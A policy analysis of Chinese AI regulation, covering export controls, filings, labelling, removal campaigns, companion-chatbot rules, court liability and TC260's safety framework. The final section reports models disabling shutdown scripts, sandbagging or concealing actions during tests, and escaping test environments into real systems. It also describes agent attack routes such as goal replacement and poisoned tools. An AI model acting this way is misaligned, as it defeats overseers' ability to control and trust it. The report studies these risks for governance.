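Release dates can help show whether Chinese review or a chip shortage delayed a model. If a company publishes a model's weights or opens a service abroad several weeks before its Chinese launch, it must have finished training, so a shortage of training chips cannot explain the gap. The company may still lack the chips to serve millions of users at home. If the model is late everywhere, the Chinese review is an unlikely cause, unless the company delayed the foreign launch to match the Chinese one.

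Commercial choices are harder to identify. A company might delay a Chinese launch because customers abroad pay more, or because its Chinese rivals give a similar product away. Some foreign developers stay out by choice. OpenAI, for example, leaves mainland China off its list of supported locations, so we can't judge how quickly the CAC works from ChatGPT's absence there.

### Selling to businesses or launching abroad

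A developer that does not want to wait can sell to customers other than the mainland public, most obviously businesses. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts in-house tools, so the developer can install an unfiled model at a bank and earn money while it prepares a public launch.

This exemption is narrower than it appears. Sabio points out that the Measures count a company as a service provider if it offers generation through an API, even without its own chatbot or app. A developer that sells a shopping app access to its API still reaches the public through that app. The app also qualifies for the lighter registration only if it uses a filed model, so its owner has a good reason to avoid a supplier whose model is unfiled.

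The second option is to launch abroad. A Chinese company does not need a generative AI filing for an app that only foreigners can use. It can learn what users want, fix mistakes and earn revenue before it deals with the CAC. This leaves a large gap in deployment safety, since the company can offer the same model to hundreds of millions of people elsewhere without any Chinese review. Foreign law may fill the gap in some countries.

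A company that also moves its headquarters abroad may face action from other parts of the Chinese state. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its head office and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. That December, the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between US$2 billion and US$2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the planning commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the deal. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. 荣 (2026), in the 南风窗 magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sees the case as an important push towards new export controls. The dispute was about who would own technology developed in China, not about content.

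### Publishing weights without a service

The third option is to publish an open-weight model. If a developer in Hangzhou uploads the weights of a new model but runs no chatbot, app or API, then on a plain reading Article 2 exempts it from the generative AI filing too, because it offers no service to the mainland public.

Whoever runs a model for the public in China must file, even if they haven't changed the model. If a company in Brazil runs it for Brazilians, nobody has to file in China.

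A developer that helps a customer run its model may still have to register its algorithm as a supplier of synthetic-media technology. It is much less clear that someone who only uploads the model file has to. General laws on cybersecurity, data and crime also apply. But none of the AI rules requires the developer to have the model tested for whether it can help with cyberattacks or weapons before uploading it.

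Most large developers also want to offer a public service in China, so the domestic rules still affect many open-weight models. The rules affect these models' political content more than their release dates.

### The export-control draft of October 2026

Until recently, a Chinese developer could publish its most capable model without telling any regulator in advance. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

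A large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) lists similar limits for agents from the draft's annex. They include the ability to break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools. Designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or below would also need a licence, as would the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors.

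A model of any size can fall under the controls because of the data it was trained on. The draft restricts models trained on China's "important data" and bans the export of those trained on its "core data", the more sensitive category. It also bans the export of advanced agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The ministry does not name any models that exceed the thresholds. 荣 identifies Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would hardly restrict DeepSeek's model, because the company has already published its weights and the controls exempt public technology. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu cannot use that exemption.

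The other exemptions are broad. The ministry explained them in a published interview, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| What a company does with a model above the thresholds | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on devices abroad | Outside the controls |
| Publishes its weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
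| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes between using a service and receiving the technology behind it. A customer who uses an API never receives the model, and the company can cut off access, but a customer who has the model on its own servers can keep using it regardless of what the company or Beijing later decides.

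The draft could have been much stricter. Officials had discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written while the talks were still going on. The options reportedly ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) also describes consultations led by the commerce ministry. For open-weight models, the ministry chose something close to the lightest option.

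### Registration and the reported clearance of DeepSeek and MiniMax

Public comments on the draft list closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. But since 16 October, companies have already had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft. They must report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the approximate price. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases in which a foreign owner takes control of Chinese technology, which would include a sale like that of Manus. It also covers exports already under way.

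On 22 October, 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes an English version in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text is less dramatic, saying that they completed the registration and then their open-source release and overseas licensing.

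Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence. The announcement does not describe officials examining a model or approving its release at this stage. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. Neither MiniMax nor DeepSeek immediately answered Reuters' questions, so the only evidence of DeepSeek's registration is the state-affiliated post.

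The process took six days at most, which suggests that registration is a minor burden for a well-known company. It is still a real change for open-weight models, because the commerce ministry now learns about a listed model before foreigners can download it. The ministry has also given itself the power to extend the duty to other cases.

### Safety or keeping technology at home

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the proposed export controls. Its spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes and mutates malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and that China wants AI to remain under human control. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) repeats this reasoning for foreign readers. Some of the proposed controls fit it well. They would ban the export of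 technology for generating malicious code and of certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

The rest of the list looks more like an effort to protect an industrial lead. It includes methods for making solar cells, which raise no concerns about losing human control, although the ministry mentions their military uses. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts say that regular updates to the list help prevent "the outflow of core technologies". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with Washington.

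The spokesperson's promise to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced is stronger evidence. A model that can help someone attack a power station remains dangerous after better models appear, but it loses its value as a trade secret. A Chinese model would also drop below the top-ten threshold if foreign developers released ten stronger models, even though it had become no safer. Improving defences may make last year's model less of a threat for some cyberattacks, but that is a weak reason to relax controls on a model that helps with biological weapons.

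The draft's treatment of open weights does not fit either aim very well. Publishing weights is the hardest kind of release to reverse, since nobody can recall the copies, yet the draft gives it an automatic licence. Publishing also gives foreign competitors a working model for free. The draft probably allows this because Beijing wants the world to use Chinese models. A company that publishes weights can still keep its training methods and data secret, so China would not lose everything of commercial value.

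玉渊谭天 defends openness partly on safety grounds. It argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let many more research institutes and government departments look for dangers. That is a real benefit, but if one of them finds that a model gives usable instructions for a pathogen, anyone who wanted the model will already have downloaded it. The draft does not require a test before publication, which would catch the same problem while the developer could still fix it.

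The draft serves both safety and the aim of keeping technology in China. Safety is most visible in the bans on particular dangerous tools, and keeping technology in China is most visible in the thresholds for general models. The draft contains no test of political content. The Chinese state can evidently assess a model's power and destination without such a test, although so far it has done this mainly to control transfers of technology.

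### The "stability tax"

Some critics argue that political control greatly hinders Chinese AI as a whole. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an article from East Asia Forum, an Australian policy site, that calls this a "stability tax". According to the article, China does well at electric cars, batteries and solar panels because they don't need to be censored, whereas generative AI is valuable because it can talk about anything, and the Party wants to control that ability.

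Chinese developers release models quickly despite the rules. The nine leading developers in SemiAnalysis' count have each released about 17 models a year since 2021. Many of these models probably needed no new filing, either because the company published only the weights or because it already had a filed service. Review can therefore be slow even while releases are fast, with most of the delay falling on newcomers and foreign companies.

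Censorship also seems to do little harm to a model's abilities. R1 did very well at mathematics and programming while refusing or deflecting most sensitive political questions. The small model that Naseh and colleagues trained to censor discussion of Taiwan scored about as well in mathematics and science as it had before. Censorship may still harm performance in subjects such as history, law or journalism, where users need frank answers and standard tests are less informative.

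The argument is most convincing on trust. According to the East Asia Forum article, most large enterprises buy from American providers or through American cloud platforms, and Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. DeepSeek's app had an estimated 171 million downloads in 2025 and 35 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, downloads for all of 2026 would be about three fifths lower than in 2025.

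Censorship is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall, since R1 was already censored when people rushed to download it in January 2025. The novelty wore off, and competitors, including Chinese ones, released better products. Governments also have reasons to avoid DeepSeek besides its political answers, such as the risk that Chinese authorities could obtain their data. Even according to the article, developers often choose Chinese open-weight models because they perform about as well for less money.

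To comply, a company also has to pay people to write keyword lists, judge thousands of answers and deal with provincial officials. Alibaba can spread this expense over a huge number of users, and some local governments reimburse companies for part of it. Even a two-month wait may be serious for a start-up with one product and a few months of money left. If the expense or delay keeps such companies from launching, neither the filing totals nor the release dates of famous models would show it.

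## Supervision after launch: labels, removals, minors and companion chatbots

After a service launches, officials turn much of their attention from the model to its users and the accounts that spread its output. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), so no regulator could read more than a small fraction of what the models produce. The CAC leaves most of the work to companies, which must label AI content, remove forbidden posts and look out for users in distress, while courts deal with some of the harm that companies fail to prevent.

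### Visible and hidden labels

Labelling addresses deception, such as a fake video of a flood or a cloned voice used to ask a pensioner for money. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required two kinds of label since 1 September 2025.

One kind of label is visible or audible to users. A video needs a notice at the start and near the picture, and a text needs one within or beside it. This duty covers services that could mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice imitation and face generation. The other kind is hidden in the file's metadata, the information a file contains about itself. It identifies the content as synthetic, names the provider that made it and gives a reference number. The rules encourage but do not require providers to add a digital watermark.

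A national standard sets out how to apply the labels. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) describes it as mandatory, unlike the standard that lists the 31 risks.

Platforms that carry other people's posts must check for labels and warn viewers according to what they find:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
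|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content | The content may be AI-generated |
| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

In all three cases the platform adds its own name and a reference number to the metadata. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates AI content and, if so, check the developers' labelling documents.

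The hidden label is easy to lose, because a screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without it. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out both labels. Platforms then have to look for traces of AI generation, which become harder to find as models improve. Article 9 also lets a provider supply content with no visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, an option that both film studios and fraudsters have reason to want. The provider must record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

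A label helps officials find the person who made a piece of content, though it doesn't remove the content. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) describes the metadata as a way of "tracing responsibility". With the provider's name and the reference number, police could ask the provider which account made a clip. They could do this for a joke about Xi Jinping as well as for a scam.

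### Penalties for missing labels

Enforcement of the labelling rules is well documented. In November 2025 the CAC issued warnings and correction orders and had some apps removed from stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. TechNode (2026) reported in February that regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, including invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary written by software, gives a much higher account total. The two counts may cover different periods.

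The best-known case involves three ByteDance products. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC found labelling failures at Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), Jimeng AI (an image and video generator) and Maoxiang (an app for talking to virtual characters). On 28 April the CAC announced that local officials had summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible.

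Reuters noted that the announcement gave no details of the penalties, so their severity is unclear. The CAC said the products had broken the Cybersecurity Law as well as the AI rules. Mills (2026) writes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that an amendment raised that law's maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan from January. That is a hundred times the limit in the recommendation rules, but the CAC did not mention a fine for ByteDance. The case does show that officials will publicly correct one of the country's largest technology companies over a duty with no obvious political content.

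### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on a list of problems for a few months. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced a four-month campaign on 30 April. The campaign is part of the *Qinglang* ("Clear and Bright") series, which The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* describes as an annual enforcement tool.

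The first phase dealt with companies and their models. MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026) lists its targets as unfiled models, weak content review, unsafe training data, poor labelling and data poisoning (planting bad material where a model will learn from it). The second phase dealt mainly with what people post. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that officials had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps.

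Those figures cover only the second phase. HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) gives separate totals for the first phase, and Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gives some totals for the previous year's campaign.

| Period | Websites, apps and other AI products | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
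| First phase, 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| Second phase, 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

The CAC's own statement on the second phase sorts its examples into seven categories:

- rewriting classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with AI to attract views, and other low-grade content that the CAC calls "digital swill"
- false information, including fake disaster footage, invented news, superstition and virtual salespeople who mislead the elderly
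- impersonation, such as putting a celebrity's face on a dancer
- violent, frightening or vulgar content
- content that harms minors, such as videos of pregnant children or disturbing cartoons
- software that runs fake accounts and posts comments as if it were a person
- AI products that break the rules, especially virtual characters with sexually explicit pictures or dialogue

Most of these would worry regulators in many countries. Fake footage of a disaster can cause panic, and a false celebrity endorsement can cost people their savings. The rule on classic novels is different because it protects an official idea of good culture, and an absurd version of *Journey to the West* doesn't obviously injure anyone.

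False information is the category most open to political use. If officials called a genuine video of a collapsed bridge fabricated, it would add one item to the total, just as a fabricated video would. None of the CAC's published examples involves criticism of the government, but the CAC chose the examples and masked the account names, so outsiders can't check them.

Officials already use the same kind of campaign against other speech. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* campaign on business information orders a two-month effort against "malicious hyping" about companies. That term could cover a customer's true complaint as well as a blackmailer's invented scandal.

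### How to read the removal figures

The table appears to show enforcement growing about sixfold between the 2025 count and the first phase in 2026, but part of that growth may reflect a difference in who was counting. TechNode (2025) reported on 12 June 2025 that Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents since late April. Eight days later, the national totals were 960,000 items and 3,500 products. If both counts used similar definitions, Shanghai accounted for about 85 per cent of the removed items.

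Shanghai's share was much smaller in 2026. According to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026), the city had removed 1.74 million posts in the second phase by late July, a little under a third of the final national total. Other provinces had evidently become more active, or at least started to report more.

Xinhua reported that the number of AI-generated audio and video clips made in China also grew fourteenfold in 2025, to over 2 billion. Removals could therefore rise sharply even if the chance of catching any one fake fell.

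The totals also don't show how many people saw an item before it disappeared, how many removals were mistakes, or how many banned users returned under another name. The CAC does not break them down by category, so 5.61 million could be mostly scams or mostly vulgar cartoons, or could include a good deal of political satire. A better test would be to post harmless labelled fakes at random times and record how quickly platforms found them, or to measure fraud losses before and after a campaign.

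The changes companies made may matter more than the removals. The CAC says Douyin, Weibo and other platforms enlarged their databases of faces, voices and forbidden samples, and that app stores rechecked apps they had already approved. Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots tightened checks on their training data and output. These tools keep working after a campaign ends. They can also find whatever officials add to the databases, so a system that recognises a film star's stolen face can recognise a caricature of a leader. Human Rights in China (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape how AI systems are designed and run, as well as what platforms allow.

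The first phase came closer to deployment safety in the technical sense. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and others strengthened their controls. The public could report data poisoning and poorly secured open-source models, according to GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area"*.

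Officials also took down nine open-source data sets, which HKCNA does not identify. The data sets may have contained poisoned data or merely politically unacceptable text. Officials treat the two as overlapping. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) lists threats to political security alongside misleading advice that injures consumers.

### Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

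The rules on human-like interactive services contain the most detailed duties to protect users. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual boyfriend or an app that comforts lonely people. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

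That boundary may be hard to apply. A teenager can start by asking a general chatbot for homework help and end up confiding in it every night. The rules do not specify how long or how personal a conversation must become before the service counts as a companion.

The final text, in City-Yuwa's full translation, bars providers from flattering users to the point of causing emotional dependence and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Providers also may not make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human company a goal of the service. These rules target the business model, since a company that earns money from the time users spend talking has a reason to keep lonely people talking.

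Other duties depend on what the user does:

| Situation | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| The user seems dependent or addicted | Show prominent reminders that the replies come from AI |
| The user has talked for two hours without a break | Remind the user of the time, and again every two hours |
| The user shows extreme emotion | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
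| The user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss | Intervene with help and promptly tell a guardian or emergency contact |
| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without prolonging the conversation |

To make this possible, users must give their age and, where needed, a guardian or emergency contact when they register. The duty to call someone could save a life, but it could also discourage people from telling the truth, especially if their family is causing their distress.

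Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the December 2025 draft required providers to bring in a human operator in cases of suicide or self-harm. The final text requires only "necessary measures" and does not mention a human takeover. This is easier for a small company to afford, but it can leave a suicidal person talking only to the chatbot.

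The rules are strictest for minors. A provider may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or virtual family member, and needs a parent's consent before offering other companion services to a child under 14. It must identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. Geopolitechs doubts that companies can easily turn such provisions into working controls. To avoid missing many children, a provider must check ages strictly, which means collecting more personal data from everyone.

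The draft rules would have banned services that simulate older users' relatives, but the final rules only require clear warnings, guidance and prompt answers to requests for help.

The rules also let users copy or delete their chat history. A company needs separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from that history, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

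### Who must assess and file

Every provider of a companion service must carry out a security assessment before launching the service or adding companion features to an existing product. It must repeat the assessment after a major technical change, when a risk to national security or the public interest appears, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider submits its report to the provincial CAC office, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect a provider that has not done the assessment properly.

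The assessment covers the provider's handling of crises and complaints, users' ages and how long they use the service. These topics fit the dangers of companion chatbots much better than the question banks of the 2025 standard do. But the rules set no pass mark. For example, a provider must describe how it detects suicidal users, but there is no limit on how many it may miss.

Providers must also follow the algorithm registration procedure in the recommendation rules, and officials check the registered information every year. Latham & Watkins seems to read this as applying to companies that already had to register, but the text refers to providers without that limit. The generative AI filing requirement still applies. App stores must check a companion app's assessment and filing, and refuse or remove an app that breaks the rules.

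Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to make corrections, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. As with the older rules, the stronger threat is an order to stop accepting new users or to close the service.

The Chinese scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) also criticise the rules, in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, for vague definitions, unclear responsibilities and a crude way of identifying vulnerable users. They would take a user's mental state into account, since a depressed 30-year-old may be in more danger than a cheerful 16-year-old. They would also separate the duties of companies that deal directly with users from those of their suppliers, and test for risks in advance.

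There is still little evidence of enforcement. MLex reports that Shanghai officials told RedNote, Bilibili and Alibaba's Qwen to strengthen protection for minors over the summer. The CAC's September examples include sexually explicit virtual characters, but none involves a company that encouraged dependence or ignored a suicidal user. Maoxiang was penalised over labelling in April, before the companion rules took effect.

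Political limits also apply to companion chatbots. The first ban in Article 8 covers subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for challenging its account of history. A chatbot comforting someone whose grandfather died in the Cultural Revolution would have to be careful about assigning blame. Software that scans intimate conversations for suicide risk could also scan them for dissent. The rules restrict sharing those conversations with third parties, except where the law provides otherwise.

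### Protections in the recommendation rules

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms deal with more ordinary harms, such as compulsive scrolling and unfair prices. According to DigiChina's translation, companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose a version that ignores their personal characteristics. Users can also delete the tags an app has attached to them. Companies must explain any algorithm that has a major effect on someone's interests.

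Apps may not use algorithms to lead minors into addiction or show them material that encourages dangerous behaviour. They must take account of older people's needs and watch for fraud aimed at them. They may not charge customers unreasonably more because of their habits. However, the final rules dropped a draft ban on discriminatory user tags.

Article 20 followed the outcry over the deaths of delivery riders. It covers how algorithms assign orders, calculate pay and set working time and rewards for riders and other workers who get their jobs through an app. Meituan says it gives riders the longest of its estimated delivery times, but an inspector would need dispatch records to confirm this.

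The rules allow officials to fine a company that denies users the choice to switch off personalisation, but for violations of the provisions on minors, workers and pricing, they only refer officials to other laws. A delivery rider with a complaint therefore depends on labour law and on how willing local officials are to apply it.

These provisions give nobody a reason to delete political speech, but others in the same document do. Article 11 requires platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in hot searches and in pop-up windows, by hand if necessary. Users who turn off personalisation stop getting recommendations based on their tastes but still see the approved material. Article 14 bans companies from manipulating hot-search lists to influence public opinion, which protects readers from paid manipulation but leaves the state's own influence over the lists in place.

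### Liability in court

People who have been harmed can also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which has 24 articles. MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) says the guidance draws on existing laws to clarify fault, platform liability and who must prove what. The guidance does not settle whether training a model on copyrighted works infringes copyright.

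CADE's *China's Supreme People's Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* reports that the court's guidance bars people from using AI to make or spread a recognisable digital copy of someone without consent. Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, reports that it also covers disclosure of personal information, algorithmic price discrimination and accidents involving self-driving cars.

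Two earlier cases show how Chinese courts apply fault-based liability to generative AI. In June 2025 a man asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him a wrong campus address. Its replies maintained that the address was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG.

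CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* explains that the court did not treat the chatbot's promise as the company's own, because a user could not reasonably rely on it. The court also applied fault liability instead of strict product liability, under which a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. Under fault liability, a wrong answer does not make the company liable unless the claimant shows that the company failed to take reasonable care.

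A claimant can still win under this approach. In a case reported in June 2026, an appeal court in Nanjing held a provider liable after its model made up information that damaged someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that this court also did not impose strict liability.

Fault liability encourages companies to take precautions, but it leaves the victim to bear the loss when a careful company's model causes harm. The top court seems comfortable with that balance, since it praised courts in its annual report, quoted by Yuanyue Dang, for respecting the "margin for error" in technological innovation. The rules on evidence will matter a great deal because the company holds the logs and test results that could prove it was careless.

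A court can't remove millions of posts in a civil case, since someone has to claim an injury first. Reputation claims can still bring in political limits, because China's Civil Code protects the names and honour of "heroes and martyrs" as well as those of living people. The standard of reasonable care could do the same. If judges base it partly on the CAC's content rules, a company that filters more will be safer in court, even if its filters block true accounts of 1989 along with false accusations.

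## Cyberattack, weapons and loss of control in the Chinese rules

Chinese officials now write in some detail, mostly in guidance, about three severe risks: large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The published rules that determine whether a service may open to the public, including the 2025 standard with its 31 risks, contain no specific test for any of these three dangers.

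The main guidance is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 wrote it under the CAC's direction, with help from one of the CAC's technical centres, and released it on 14 September, according to the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC, which reviews chatbots before launch, therefore knows about these dangers, whether or not it tests for them.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

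The first version, which TC260 published in September 2024, divided risks into those inherent in AI and those from its misuse, as China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) explains. It already included loss of control. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report.

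In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added that a model's intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap before any of this happened. It also made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. A third group of risks covered AI's wider effects on areas such as jobs and ethics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version went deeper into catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first, and highlighted its call for a national system of AI safety assessment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that TC260 had begun to explore ways of grading risks.

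These earlier versions also mention weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) lists the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons among the risks that TC260 identified.

The biggest change in version 3.0 is that TC260 treats loss of control partly as something that has already started. It lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the ordinary weaknesses of models, next to hallucinations. A model pursuing a task may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions.

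A separate box gives examples from industry reports. Some models that received a shutdown command changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Some broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and then entered real systems.

TC260 does not name the models. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did something similar on a smaller scale when it got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

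The passages on cyberattack cover two dangers. One is that people with little skill can now launch a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language. The other is that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that stands in its way. TC260 writes that the result could be a large security incident without warning.

In the preface, TC260 goes further and says that AI has begun to speed up its own development through models that improve themselves. It asks whether AI's pace and direction could exceed what humans can predict and control. Thorbecke (2026) cites this passage in the column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, which argues that the United States and China should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

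TC260 proposes much less on catastrophic risks than this language might suggest. It says that China should "actively study" widely agreed guidelines for them, and in the same paragraph calls AI innovation the first priority. Some of the risks it lists also have little to do with what foreign researchers call safety. One is that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software.

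### Grades of risk and rules for agents

TC260 grades a risk by where people use the AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. These criteria are the same as in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, but state media stress that version 3.0 ties safety measures more closely to the grade (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)).

The public-opinion clause in the binding rules does not cover what a model can do. The intelligence criterion could fill that gap, but the scale criterion could reopen it. For example, a model that writes excellent attack code but is used only by fifty of its developer's staff would rank high on intelligence and very low on scale. If officials average the criteria, they may treat it as less serious than a popular homework app. For severe risks, it would be safer to treat any model with a high intelligence grade as serious, regardless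 of its other grades.

The longest of the three appendices is a framework for managing the risks of agents. The main text describes four ways an agent can go wrong. It may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its login details. It may misunderstand its task, or someone may replace its goal. Its tools may return poisoned information. Its memory may be wrong, or an attacker may corrupt or steal it.

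Most of these are familiar computer security problems, and a company can reduce them with familiar methods, such as denying payroll access to an agent that books train tickets. A model that hides its abilities is much harder to deal with, because limiting its permissions does not reveal what it could do with more access.

The CAC and other bodies had already issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, which name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Straits Times, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. The newspaper describes these as requirements, but it mentions no pass mark, filing or penalty that would make them work like the CAC's review.

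### What is binding

Version 3.0 is not mandatory, and ignoring it currently breaks no law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. The fuller Chinese interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), compares it to a ruler. Companies have some reason to follow the framework because officials may one day judge them against it, especially since TC260 has turned guidance into a national standard before.

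Other recent documents also mention severe risks or emergencies, but they leave much the same gap:

| Document | Force | What it adds on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding law | General language on monitoring, assessing and supervising AI risks |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | AI security incidents join earthquakes and epidemics on a list for monitoring and prevention |
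| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI, September 2025 | Guidance | Types and grades of incident, with steps for each stage of a response |
| Guidelines on agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Deceptive models, resistance to shutdown, autonomous cyberattack |

The national plan suggests that the government takes the possibility of an AI disaster seriously, and Zhang and colleagues read it that way. But the same list includes network data security, so not every entry necessarily refers to a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues also quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. However, a government plan does not specify what a developer should test before a launch.

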